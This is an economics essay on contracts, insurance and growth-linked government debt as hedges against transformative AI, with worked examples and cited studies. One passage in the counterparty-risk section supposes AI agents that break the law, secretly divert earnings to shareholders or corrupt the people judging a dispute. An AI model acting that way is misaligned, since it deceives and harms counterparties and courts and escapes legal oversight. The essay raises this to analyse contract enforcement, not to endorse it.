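Asking for protection can reveal that a person expects to need it. The economist Rasmusen gives the example of a professional athlete who asks an employer for extra health insurance. The employer may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the athlete feels unwell and offer a lower salary, so the athlete has good reason not to ask.

The same can happen to an AI company that rents a data centre and wants the right to leave if its revenue collapses. Suppose the landlord would lose $50 million if the company left. An average tenant has a 2% chance of collapse, so the clause should cost about $1 million. But if the landlord believes that tenants who ask for it have a 10% chance, the price will be $5 million. Financially sound tenants will find this too expensive and won't ask. Those who still ask will mostly be the weak ones, which confirms the landlord's suspicion.

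This reasoning explains why cover would be expensive or thin, but not why it would be absent, since a sound tenant could still ask for protection too small to attract weak tenants. The clause disappears altogether only if writing it also costs something. If the small clause is worth $50,000 to the tenant and lawyers charge $100,000 to draft it, the tenant will do without. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, proves that when drafting or enforcement is costly, private information leaves more gaps in contracts than if both sides had the same information.

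The side offering the protection may also know more. *The Insurance is the Lemon* (Hartman-Glaser and Hébert, 2020) models a lender who knows better than the borrower how closely an index follows the borrower's circumstances. The lender charges a premium for linking repayments to the index, and the borrower may prefer an ordinary loan because the premium might buy no protection. A worker whose bank offered a mortgage tied to an "AI displacement index" would have the same doubt.

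Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find signalling implausible for global financial crises, because hardly anyone has private information about them. It is more plausible for AI, because developers know much more about their systems than others do. If signalling matters, developers will seldom volunteer clauses about the harm their systems might cause. Such clauses will be more common where a law or an industry's standard contract imposes them on everyone, because a developer reveals nothing by accepting a clause that all its competitors must accept.

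### Losses that fall on everyone

Contracts can spread a loss but cannot reduce it. Mutual insurance works because policyholders' houses rarely burn down at the same time. In Mukerji and Tallon's account, even people who can trade every possible contract will all be poorer in states where total wealth is lower. If an AI catastrophe cuts total wealth from 1,000 units to 600, contracts can only determine who bears the loss of 400.

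AI owners could afford to insure workers against a collapse in labour's share of income, but in an investment bust most potential sellers of insurance will be losing money at the same time, and after a global catastrophe there may be no one left with a surplus to pay claims.

A smaller catastrophe could still be insurable at a high price. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and each policyholder has a 1% chance of a loss every year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If instead a single AI failure would hit every policyholder at once, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but on average once a century it will owe $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but to be sure of paying in the second, the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve. If investors want an extra 5%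 a year for putting that money at risk, the yearly premium for each policy rises from about $10,000 to $60,000.

Theory therefore predicts that private insurers will cap their AI policies or exclude events that could hit many customers at once. Investors should be more willing to cover disasters that are small compared with their total wealth. Governments can take on larger losses because they can borrow and spread the cost over decades, but only if lenders still trust them after the disaster.

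### Payments that fail when they fall due

An upheaval increases counterparty risk, since a bank that sold protection against an AI bust might fail in the bust and courts might stop working. Even a working court may excuse a debtor who is able to pay. O'Keefe describes legal doctrines that release people from a contract, and states from a treaty, when circumstances change drastically. A debtor could argue that transformative AI is such a change. This defence would be weaker if the contract named AI as the event it covers.

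AI could also help a debtor cheat. *Law-Following AI 3*, an essay on agreements made before advanced AI exists, considers a company whose AI agents are willing to break the law. The agents could earn money outside the company and pass it secretly to the shareholders, or corrupt the people judging a dispute. If the agents reliably obeyed the law, other parties would have more reason to sign such agreements.

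According to Forethought, most common-law countries generally do not let people sign away income they expect from a contract that does not yet exist. The law also restricts signing away guaranteed future income, to protect people from rash decisions. The parties to a hedge could put money into escrow, where a third party holds it until the outcome is known, but they cannot deposit wealth they have not yet received.

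How much this matters depends on how governments distribute the new wealth. If they auction rights to new resources, money in escrow today can buy those rights later, so a contract staked on present wealth will work. If they give every citizen an equal claim, present wealth may become almost irrelevant. A household with $100,000 today and a later windfall of $10 million could put everything it owns into escrow and still stake only about 1% of its eventual wealth. If governments forbid selling these claims, people cannot trade them under any contract.

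### Paying in advance

The most direct remedy is to collect the money at the start, as catastrophe bonds do. A court or trustee then only has to release existing funds, but someone must lock up a dollar for every dollar of cover. The collateral must also keep its value in the state where it is needed. Long-term bonds would probably fall in price in an AI boom, so they would be a poor choice for a contract that pays out in one.

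Short contracts reduce the chance that the seller fails or the trigger becomes meaningless before payment is due, but they leave the buyer exposed to a rise in price. A worker with a 1% chance of losing their job might pay about $500 to insure $50,000 of income for a year. If bad news during the year raised that chance to 20%, the next year's policy would cost about $10,000. The first policy would have covered a sudden job loss during the year, but not a gradual increase in the risk of losing the job later.

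Parties to a longer contract can set dates for renegotiation, which lets them replace a trigger that no longer measures anything useful. But, as with an expiry date, the stronger side will set the new terms. O'Keefe suggests leaving some of these decisions to experts, standing dispute boards or arbitrators. That would protect the weaker party only if the stronger one obeyed the ruling. If payment problems are the main reason contracts go unwritten, we would expect the AI contracts that people do sign to be small and short-term, with the money set aside in advance.

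A payout after human extinction is worthless. Two people can still bet on extinction if the one who doubts it will happen pays first, so the other can spend the money beforehand. Suppose the doubter gives the believer $1,000 today, and the believer agrees to repay $2,000 in ten years if humanity survives. If both value a dollar equally now and in ten years, the believer gains on average if the chance of extinction in that time is above 50%, and the doubter gains if it is below.

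This bet is in effect a loan at about 7% a year. A believer who could borrow from a bank at 5% would owe only about $1,630 after ten years, and the bank could not collect after extinction either. The bet therefore makes financial sense only for a believer who cannot borrow at a lower rate. The doubter also faces the risk that the believer, expecting the world to end, will save nothing for the repayment. Asking for collateral would not help much, because a believer with $2,000 of property could sell it and spend the money now.

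## Growth-linked debt: simulations and market prices

Governments are natural users of contracts tied to growth, because they owe large debts and repay them with taxes on the whole economy. The Banque de France puts government debt in advanced economies at 71% of GDP in 2007 and 122% in 2021. The debt ratio, a government's debt divided by its GDP, changes from one year to the next as follows:

d₁ = d₀ × (1 + r) / (1 + g) − s

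Here d₀ is this year's ratio, d₁ is next year's, r is the interest rate and g is GDP growth. The primary surplus, s, is tax revenue minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP. Interest raises the ratio, while growth and surpluses lower it.

Suppose debt equals 100% of GDP, the primary surplus is zero, and the interest rate and growth are both 4% before adjusting for inflation, so the debt ratio stays at 100%. If GDP then shrinks by 1% a year for three years while the government keeps paying 4%, the ratio rises to 116%. A bond whose yearly interest payment, or coupon, equals growth would pay nothing in those years, and the ratio would reach only 103%. If the principal also shrank with GDP, the ratio would stay at 100%. If GDP instead grew by 10% a year for five years, ordinary debt would fall to 76% of GDP, while growth-linked debt would stay at 100%.

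The coupon should follow nominal GDP, which includes inflation, as *Benefits of GDP-indexed bonds for issuing countries, investors and international financial stability* (Cabrillac, Gauvin and Gossé, 2017) recommends. If it followed only real growth, an unexpected fall in inflation would still raise the debt-to-GDP ratio. However, no coupon formula protects the primary surplus. Tax revenue still falls in a slump, and the government has to borrow to cover the gap.

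### How much the premium matters

Economists have tested growth-linked bonds by simulating many possible paths for growth and comparing the resulting debt. Borensztein and Mauro (2004), in *The case for GDP-indexed bonds*, varied their assumptions about how governments adjust their budgets and how those adjustments affect output, and found that the bonds could make debt crises substantially less likely. Blanchard, Mauro and Acalin, in *The Case for Growth-Indexed Bonds in Advanced Economies Today* (2016), reached a similar conclusion for rich countries. In their simulations, the bonds limited debt most in the upper tail, the small share of futures in which debt grows fastest.

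Investors may want a higher return for bearing the risk of low growth. In a column on the economics website VoxEU, Blanchard and colleagues warn that a high enough premium would raise debt in the normal case by more than the bonds reduce it in the bad case. Even a small premium can do this, as a simple example separate from their simulations shows. A government starts with debt of 100% of GDP, runs no primary surplus for twenty years and pays 4% on ordinary debt. Growth averages 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each year's growth is independent of the last. Growth-linked debt pays the growth rate plus any premium.

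| Share of debt linked to growth | Premium | Debt in the middle case | Debt in the worst 1 in 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 116% or more |
| One fifth | None | 100% | 112% or more |
| One fifth | 1 point | 104% | 117% or more |
| All | None | 100% | 100% |
| All | 1 point | 121% | 121% |

A premium of one point on all the debt adds 21 points to the debt ratio whatever happens to growth, which is worse than a one-in-twenty run of bad luck with ordinary debt. If the government links only a fifth of its debt, the premium cancels the small reduction in risk. *Growth-indexed Bonds and Debt Distribution* (Acalin, 2018) found something similar in estimates for actual countries. The effect varied with the country and the formula, but the upper tail of the debt distribution hardly shrank when growth-indexed bonds made up only a realistic share of the debt. Governments usually replace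 bonds as they mature, so even one that issued only growth-linked debt from now on would need years to reach a large share, and AI may change growth before then.

Supporters also argue, as a VoxEU primer explains, that steadier debt lowers the risk of default and so raises the amount a government can safely owe. In the primer's example, lenders abandon a government if its debt passes 150% of GDP. With ordinary debt, the government could start at about 129% and stay under the limit in nineteen cases out of twenty. If all its debt were linked to growth, it could start at 150% with no premium, but at only 124% with a one-point premium.

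Both the example and the simulations assume that future growth will resemble past growth. AI could make growth much less predictable, which would make the insurance worth more. If the standard deviation of growth were 5 points instead of 2, ordinary debt would have a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding about 145% of GDP, and growth-linked debt would be safer even with a one-point premium. But investors would probably want a larger premium for the added risk.

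### Trills

The economist Robert Shiller proposed a broader version of the idea in 1993, in *Macro Markets*. People would trade long-term claims on national incomes, as they now trade shares in companies. Shiller and Mark Kamstra later proposed that governments sell a security called a trill, which would pay its owner one trillionth of the country's GDP every year forever. If GDP were $30 trillion, a trill would pay $30, and if GDP then rose by half, it would pay $45.

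A trill has no repayment date, so its price depends heavily on expected growth. If investors require a return R and expect payments to grow at a rate G, the price is the next payment divided by R − G. A trill with a next payment of $30, a required return of 7% and expected growth of 4% costs $1,000. If expected growth rose to 5% and the required return stayed the same, the price would rise to $1,500. If the required return also rose, to 8%, the price would stay at $1,000, and the owner would gain only as the payments grew.

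The owner of a trill would not have to guess which companies will profit from AI, but trills are a weak hedge for workers. The worker in Chen's baseline singularity, who loses $12,500 a year when output rises by half, would need trills already paying $25,000 a year to make up the loss. At $1,000 each, these would cost about $830,000, compared with about $150,000 for AI shares. Claims on the incomes of narrower groups could be better hedges. If people could trade a claim on the average earnings of translators, a translator could sell it and collect the difference if those earnings fell. But few people have a reason to take the other side of that trade.

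### When the tax base shrinks

GDP-linked debt protects a government only if its tax revenue rises and falls with GDP. The example below, which is not a forecast, shows what happens when AI breaks that link. GDP starts at 100, and workers receive 60% of it. The government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 10%, so it collects 22 in total, 18 from labour and 4 from capital. Its debt is 100. The table shows the debt as a multiple of yearly revenue, assuming the principal of GDP-linked debt moves in proportion to GDP.

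| Outcome | GDP | Labour share | Revenue | Ordinary debt ÷ revenue | GDP-linked debt ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 22 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Investment bust | 90 | 60% | 19.8 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Boom, gains shared | 150 | 60% | 33 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Boom, labour share halves | 150 | 30% | 24 | 4.2 | 6.25 |

In the last row the economy grows by half but revenue rises by only 9%, because income has moved from workers to lightly taxed owners of capital. Ordinary debt becomes slightly easier to carry. GDP-linked debt grows to 150, which leaves the government in worse shape than in the bust. To bring the debt back to 4.5 times revenue, it would have to raise the tax on capital from 10% to almost 19%.

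The same bond partly hedges the households that own it. Wages in this boom fall by 15 a year, from 60 to 45. Even if wage earners owned the entire national debt, the extra 50 of principal would earn them only about 2 a year at 4% interest. If the government taxed wages to pay that interest, wage earners would be paying themselves. A bond linked to tax revenue would suit the treasury better, since the debt would grow only to 109, but the government could then reduce what it owed by cutting taxes.

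The halved labour share is an extreme assumption. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and hardly changes unemployment, which would leave the tax base roughly as it is.

If wages keep up with output, growth already does a lot to reduce the burden of ordinary US debt. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, use Congressional Budget Office rules of thumb to estimate the effect of growth on the budget. If productivity grows 0.1 points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue, but its mandatory spending, on programmes such as pensions and health care, falls by only $43 billion. The office projects that debt will rise from 100% of GDP to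 172% by 2055. Lustig and colleagues calculate that half a point more growth each year would hold it to about 124%.

A treasury that issued GDP-linked bonds would give up much of this gain in exchange for lower debt payments if growth were weak. That is a reasonable trade for a government that fears a bust. Ordinary bondholders depend on Congress not to give the gain away, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. The calculation also relies on revenue growing slightly faster than GDP, because higher incomes push households into higher tax brackets. In the last row of the table, revenue grows far more slowly than GDP, and most of the gain disappears.

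### What investors charged

GDP warrants offer some evidence of the premium investors might demand. Igan, Kim and Levy (2022), in *The Premia on State-Contingent Sovereign Debt Instruments*, studied warrants that Argentina, Greece and Ukraine issued in their debt restructurings of 2005, 2012 and 2015. They simulated each country's growth, inflation and exchange rate 500 times, calculated what the warrant would pay each time, and discounted those payments at a rate that allowed for default risk. The market price was usually lower than this model value, and they measured the premium as the extra yearly discount that would make the two equal.

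Over the first five years the premium averaged 12.5 percentage points in Argentina, 4.25 in Greece and 6.65 in Ukraine. For an investor who would otherwise discount at 10% a year, the Argentine premium cuts the value of a payment due in ten years by about two-thirds, and the Greek premium by about a third. If the government in the earlier twenty-year example paid even the Greek premium on all its debt, that debt would rise from 100% to more than 220% of GDP.

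An earlier study of Argentina's warrants by Costa, Chamon and Ricci (2008) found that the premium fell by about 6 points in the first two years. Economists took the fall as a sign of a novelty premium that would fade as investors got used to the warrants. Igan and colleagues, with more years of data, found that it did not fade.

| Country | Average premium, first two years | Average premium, next three years |
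|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 9.4 points | 15.8 points |
| Greece | −0.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Ukraine | 6.1 points | 7.2 points |

The premium is whatever the model fails to explain, so it includes the model's errors. Argentina's premium was −30 points in 2020, largely because the model projected a lasting pandemic slump while investors expected a quick recovery. Investors also had reason to demand more for the warrants than for GDP-linked bonds, because the warrants had thresholds and their issuers had recently defaulted. Greek warrants were also expensive to trade: the gap between their buying and selling prices was equivalent to 2.1 points of yield, compared with 0.4 for ordinary ten-year Greek bonds. A government with good credit that sold a simple GDP-linked bond would very likely pay a lower premium, but these prices don't show how much lower.

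Igan and colleagues explain the premium's persistence through ambiguity, much as Mukerji and Tallon explain missing markets. Investors worry that their growth forecasts are wrong, and a small error decides whether a warrant pays when growth is near the threshold. They should therefore demand the largest premium in good times, when growth is close to the threshold, and a smaller one in recessions, when payment is unlikely anyway. The data fit this prediction only loosely. The correlation between the premium and the past year's growth in industrial production is 0.14, and it is close to zero over shorter periods.

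If the explanation is right, a warrant that paid when AI pushed growth above, say, 6% would sell at its deepest discount when growth was approaching 6%. A government would do better to sell such warrants while growth that fast still looked unlikely.

Investors in catastrophe bonds often compare prices using the multiple, which is the spread (the yearly payment above the safe interest rate) divided by the expected loss. Suppose investors want 4 percentage points a year above the expected loss for taking on risk. A bond with an expected loss of 2% would pay a spread of 6%, a multiple of 3. One with an expected loss of 0.5% would pay 4.5%, a multiple of 9. Cover against rare disasters can therefore look very expensive even when investors charge the same amount for risk. The multiple is also only as reliable as the estimate of expected loss. For the two estimates used earlier for an AI catastrophe,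 a spread of 9% would be a multiple of 90 if the expected loss is 0.1% and 1.8 if it is 5%.

### Interest rates as a signal of AI growth

Since no government sells a bond that pays out on AI growth alone, economists have looked for investors' expectations in the prices of ordinary bonds. Chow and colleagues start from a standard formula for the real interest rate:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is expected growth in consumption per person, and σ measures how readily people shift spending between years in response to interest rates. The term ρ covers impatience and the chance of dying before the money is repaid. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% yearly chance of human extinction would add about one percentage point to ρ, and so to the interest rate.

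Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using forecasts and bond yields from many countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. However, growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The formula's prediction that faster growth raises rates would also fail if people cared only about their income relative to others, or if new products kept extra money as valuable as before.

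When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online in January 2023, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen a good deal since. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds that compensate for inflation, known as TIPS, was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It reached 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that the government sold 30-year TIPS in August at that yield, the highest in nearly 25 years. Buyers paid $88 per $100 of principal, before the inflation adjustment, for a bond first sold in February at a yield of 2.473%. The February buyers had lost about a tenth of their money in six months. A GDP-linked bond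 might offset that kind of loss if growth were the cause.

A bond's price averages over possible futures, so a yield near 3% can be consistent with investors seeing some chance of 30% growth. Suppose they think the real rate will stay at 2% unless AI growth takes off in five years, when growth of 30% would push it to 31% under the formula with σ at 1. A ten-year yield of 2.91% would then match a 12% chance of takeoff. If the ordinary rate is 2.5%, the chance falls to about 6%. Nobody knows the ordinary rate to within half a point, so the yield can't show whether investors take the possibility seriously. It also can't distinguish takeoff from extinction, since a yearly extinction risk of a little under 1% would also raise the yield from 2% to 2.91%.

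Other forces have pushed rates up too. Tipswatch blames inflation from the war in Iran and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth, and more to inflation and government deficits. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that AI contributed even that much. Long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November 2026, and Brooks infers that deficits are the real cause. But this is only one week of evidence, and investors worried about permits for data centres may not have changed their expectations of growth in the 2030s.

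*AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) compares today's yields with those of the 1990s. US output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, up from 1.7%. Based on that boom, Klein argues that real rates are lower now than a lasting surge in productivity would make them.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines yields around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have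 passed. The estimated rate rose by about a percentage point after 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in three-day windows around similar AI release dates.

These results are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' formula predicts, if a better AI model makes investors expect more growth. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for investors to become more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about extinction, each time AI improved faster than expected. Both studies end in 2025, before the sharpest rise in yields.

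One alternative is that good AI news makes US government debt safer, because faster growth brings in more tax, so lenders would accept a lower yield. Lustig and colleagues favour this explanation. Another is that the gains go to people who hold shares, while everyone else becomes poorer or less secure and saves more in safe bonds. Maresca's model, presented in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), uses a similar mechanism. In its baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

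If Maresca is right, the real interest rate would be a poor trigger for a contract meant to protect workers, because it could fall in the same boom that hurts them. In such a boom, with interest near zero and growth at 11%, the ratio of ordinary government debt to GDP would fall by about a tenth every year, even with no primary surplus, and would be 41% lower after five years. A government that had linked all its debt to GDP would get none of that reduction, while its revenue from taxes on wages lagged behind the economy.

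## What has been issued and what failed to sell

Investors bought a record $25.6 billion of catastrophe bonds in 2025, according to Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). Governments have issued very little growth-linked debt except when they could not pay what they already owed. The difference is due partly to high premiums and partly to law, politics and the needs of particular buyers and sellers.

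### Promises to creditors

The IMF's *State-Contingent Debt Instruments for Sovereigns* (2017) traces the use of such instruments in debt restructurings to the Brady deals of 1989 to 1997, in which commercial banks swapped their loans to struggling countries for tradable bonds. Some bonds entitled holders to extra payments if the debtor prospered. Honduras, Costa Rica, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and Bosnia linked these payments to GDP, while Mexico, Venezuela and Nigeria linked theirs to oil.

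Argentina, Greece and Ukraine later gave GDP warrants to creditors who accepted losses. The table shows those losses in present value, which counts later payments as worth less than earlier ones. The figures exclude the value of the warrants.

| Warrant | Creditors' loss | What the warrant pays | Limit on payments | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2005 and 2010 | 77% | 5% of the amount by which real GDP exceeds a set level | 48% of face value in total | 20 |
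| Greece, 2012 | 65% | 1.5 times the amount by which real growth exceeds a set rate | 1% of face value a year | 27 |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 28% | 15% of the value of growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of the value of growth above 4%, if GDP exceeds $125.4 billion | 1% of GDP a year from 2021 to 2025, then none | 20 |

Warrants help the two sides settle when they disagree about the future. Suppose creditors expect growth of 5% a year and think the government can repay 70 cents on the dollar, while the government expects 2% and offers 50 cents. The government can pay the 50 cents and promise more if growth reaches 5%. It expects the promise to cost little, while the creditors think it is worth a lot. This disagreement makes the deal possible, whereas in Forethought's examples both sides gained even though they agreed on the odds. Someone who doubts that transformative AI is coming should likewise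 be happy to promise away part of the gains from it.

Governments can make such promises carelessly. A finance minister in a debt crisis cares far more about this year's payments than about payments in fifteen years, and the IMF thinks this made some of the warrants relatively generous. Under Ukraine's 2015 terms, a single year of 30% growth after 2025 would have cost the government about 10.6% of GDP.

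These warrants gave the governments no relief in a slump. By contrast, the bond Grenada issued in its 2015 restructuring lets the government postpone payments for six months if a hurricane causes $15 million to $30 million of damage, and for twelve months if the damage is greater. A regional insurer's model estimates the damage, so nobody has to wait for an official survey. Grenada can use the clause up to three times.

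### Growth-linked debt in ordinary times

In March 2017, Cabrillac and colleagues wrote that no government had yet issued a GDP-indexed bond on the financial markets. Portugal had come closest with the five-year certificates it sold to savers from 2013. Their interest in the last two years rose with GDP growth, but holders could not trade them. The certificates also guaranteed a minimum rate, which limited how much the government could save in a recession. Turkey, India and Mexico guaranteed a minimum return on their state-contingent bonds too. Investors often insist on a minimum, which removes much of the insurance the government wanted.

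Uruguay's 2014 bond is more relevant to workers. Its principal follows a wage index over 30 years, and the government sold it privately to a public social security fund. The bond suited the fund, whose long-term obligations follow wages, and the government, which collects more tax when wages rise.

A wage-linked bond would protect a treasury in the kind of boom where a GDP-linked bond hurts it. In the earlier example of a boom in which the labour share halves, total wages fall by a quarter. If the number of workers stayed the same, wage-linked debt would fall from 100 to 75, or 3.1 times the government's revenue, compared with 6.25 times for GDP-linked debt. But if AI eliminated the worst-paid jobs first, the average wage of those still working would rise, and the government would owe more.

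Official lenders have also tried state-contingent loans. Between 2007 and 2017, the French development agency made 16 loans, worth €344 million in all, to five low-income countries. Each borrower can postpone principal payments in a year when its exports fall below 95% of their average over the previous five years. No country had done so by 2017.

### Why rich countries have not issued it

In late 2016, IMF staff surveyed the debt managers of 20 advanced and 8 emerging or developing economies. None planned to issue state-contingent debt soon, although some said a general fall in growth was the greatest risk to their finances. Debt offices were more sceptical than central banks. The IMF suggests this is because debt offices focus on immediate borrowing costs, while central banks pay more attention to the economy as a whole.

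The first government to issue GDP-linked bonds would bear most of the cost of making them familiar, because it would pay investors extra for an instrument that few people know how to price or trade. Later issuers would benefit from its experience. The extra cost can last. After the United States had issued more than $1 trillion of inflation-linked bonds, one estimate still put their premium at about 0.4 percentage points, or $4 billion a year on each trillion. The IMF suggests that several governments could issue GDP-linked bonds at the same time and share the initial cost, but most members of its executive board saw little scope for official institutions to lead the creation of a large market.

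Splitting government debt between ordinary and state-contingent bonds also makes each kind harder to sell. Investors accept lower interest on ordinary bonds partly because they can sell them at any moment, so the IMF suggests keeping state-contingent debt to something like 10–25% of the total. But Acalin estimated that a realistic share would barely reduce the risk of very high debt, so a government could pay to create a new market and get little insurance.

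Data revisions also deter investors. Governments have more often linked bonds to market prices than to economic statistics, partly because market prices are not revised. Investors may also suspect a government of understating growth to save money. The IMF argues that persistent understatement is unlikely because politicians like to announce strong growth. That argument is weaker when a large payment depends on a single year's figure.

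The costs and benefits of GDP-linked debt also fall on different politicians. A finance minister who issues it accepts a higher interest rate now for protection that may only help a successor ten years later. Issuing a GDP warrant lets the minister settle a crisis now and leaves the payments to a successor. Short-sightedness can explain why governments issue warrants but avoid the bonds that would protect them.

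Some governments also need this insurance less. The IMF counts the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Switzerland as issuers of reserve currencies, which central banks and investors around the world hold for safety. Investors often rush to buy these countries' bonds in a crisis, which makes borrowing cheaper just as tax receipts fall. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is therefore among the countries with the weakest general case for issuing GDP-linked debt. That protection might be weaker in an AI investment bust if investors also doubted that the government could repay.

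Lawyers and economists have at least made GDP-linked bonds easier to draft. In November 2015 the Bank of England hosted a workshop on why these bonds did not already exist and whether each potential issuer was waiting for others to move. Participants discussed the first version of the London term sheet, a set of standard terms. Investment managers, lawyers and Bank of England economists drafted it, according to the International Capital Market Association's web page *Climate Resilient Debt Clauses (CRDCs)*. Under these terms, interest and principal follow nominal GDP. A government that had borrowed $100 at 1% would owe $120 and pay $1.20 a year in interest if nominal GDP rose by 20%, or owe $90 and pay 90 cents if it fell by 10%.

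Allen & Overy's *London Term Sheet (English Law Version)* (2017) sets out a bond for the fictitious Republic of Arcadia and states that no actual government was considering a transaction. A standard contract removes one obstacle but gives a minister no reason to pay more today.

Inflation-linked bonds faced similar doubts before governments in rich countries began to issue them widely in the 1980s and 1990s. Pension funds wanted them because they owed pensions that rose with prices. Inflation was hard to predict, and investors trusted the price indices. Even so, adoption in the United States took several years and a strong push from the Treasury. The IMF thought in 2017 that uncertainty about growth might create similar demand for GDP-linked bonds. AI has added to that uncertainty, but no group of investors needs an income linked to GDP as clearly as pension funds need one linked to prices.

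### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers started using catastrophe bonds in the 1990s, after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 left many of them short of money and cover. The bonds were long a small part of the market but have recently grown rapidly. Issuance rose from just under $17.7 billion in 2024 to $25.6 billion in 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Catastrophe Bond Market Shatters Records in 2025* (2026) counted 122 transactions that year. Investors held $61.3 billion in outstanding bonds at the end of 2025. Artemis (2026) puts issuance in the first half of 2026 at just under $18 billion, more than in all of 2024.

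Most sponsors are insurers and reinsurers, which insure other insurers. They need the money because a single hurricane can produce more claims than they can comfortably pay, and regulators and customers expect them to meet those claims. Fifteen sponsors entered the market for the first time in 2025, a record according to Artemis. The buyers are mainly specialist funds that invest for pension funds and other large institutions. These investors like the bonds because a hurricane in Florida usually has little effect on the rest of their portfolio.

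Insurers have also sponsored bonds covering cyberattacks since 2023, but property damage accounts for at least $23.9 billion of the 2025 total. Insurers have modelled storms and earthquakes for decades, but they have few past examples of a cyberattack that hits thousands of companies at once, and even fewer of an AI catastrophe. An AI catastrophe that shut down power grids or banks would probably also lower the value of the bond buyers' other investments.

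### Contingent convertibles

Banks issue contingent convertibles largely because regulators count them as capital. Basel III, the international banking rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, requires a bank to have loss-absorbing capital worth at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily). Shares and retained profits must supply at least 4.5 percentage points of this, and contingent convertibles can supply the other 1.5. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets can therefore raise $3 billion of the required $12 billion by selling them.

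Bank shareholders usually prefer issuing these bonds to issuing more shares, which would reduce their stake in the profits. In many countries the bank can also deduct the interest from its taxable income. Ordinary debt would be cheaper still, but it does not count towards the 6% requirement. Banks accept the clause that writes off or converts the debt because the bond would not count without it.

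No rule does the same for GDP-linked debt. The IMF proposes taking better account of state-contingent debt in its own assessments of whether countries can repay and in multi-country fiscal rules such as the European Union's. If GDP-linked bonds counted for less than ordinary debt under a borrowing limit, a government close to the limit would have an immediate reason to issue them. Voters might reasonably object if the bonds cost more than the protection was worth.

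### The longevity bond that found too few buyers

Pension funds lose money when their members live longer than expected. In November 2004 the European Investment Bank, the EU's development lender, and the French bank BNP Paribas announced a bond to protect them. According to The Actuary's *Striking the Right Note*, the bond was worth £540 million and would run for 25 years, with a first annual payment of £50 million. Later payments would fall in line with deaths among men in England and Wales who were 65 at the outset. If 0.8% of them died in the first year, the second payment would be 99.2% of the first. A pension fund holding the bond would therefore receive more if these men lived longer.

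BNP Paribas told IPE, a magazine for pension investors, that it had not found enough interest for a full issue, although the bond seemed well designed. The bond used official death rates, a lender with excellent credit backed it, and the reinsurer PartnerRe would ultimately bear the longevity risk, according to the ECB (2006). BNP Paribas added that asset managers often had no mandate to manage longevity risk. Those managers therefore could not easily buy a product that the pension funds needed.

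MacMinn and Brockett's *On the Failure success of the Market for Longevity Bonds* lists other proposed explanations, including the amount of capital the bond required. A pension fund had to pay for the whole stream of payments to insure a small part of it. If a fund expected 80% of the men to be alive after ten years and 82% were, the bond would pay £41 million that year instead of £40 million. Holders would have tied up £540 million to receive that extra £1 million. The index also might not reflect a fund's own losses, because the fund's members might be women or live longer than the average man.

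In 2009 the World Bank proposed a longevity bond in Chile, but it attracted too little demand, as the European Investment Bank's had. The reinsurer Swiss Re did sell a longevity bond in 2010, and in December 2003 it had sold a three-year bond that protected it against a jump in deaths. Blake, Cairns and Dowd (2006) analyse the 2003 bond alongside the European Investment Bank's. Investors in the 2003 bond earned interest for taking a risk for three years, whereas pension funds buying the European Investment Bank's bond would have had to learn a new market and commit money for 25 years.

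An AI contract for workers would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The ECB notes that people of the same age cannot insure each other against their whole group living longer, and no company can sell contracts to people not yet born. That leaves governments, which could borrow to support today's workers if AI reduces wages for most of them, then repay the debt from the income of a richer economy, provided they can tax it.

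### Contracts on economic statistics and computing costs

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Kalshi, a prediction market regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, lists contracts on published statistics such as GDP growth and the unemployment rate. These contracts are short-term, and both sides put up the money in advance, as theory would predict for people who cannot rely on each other to pay later.

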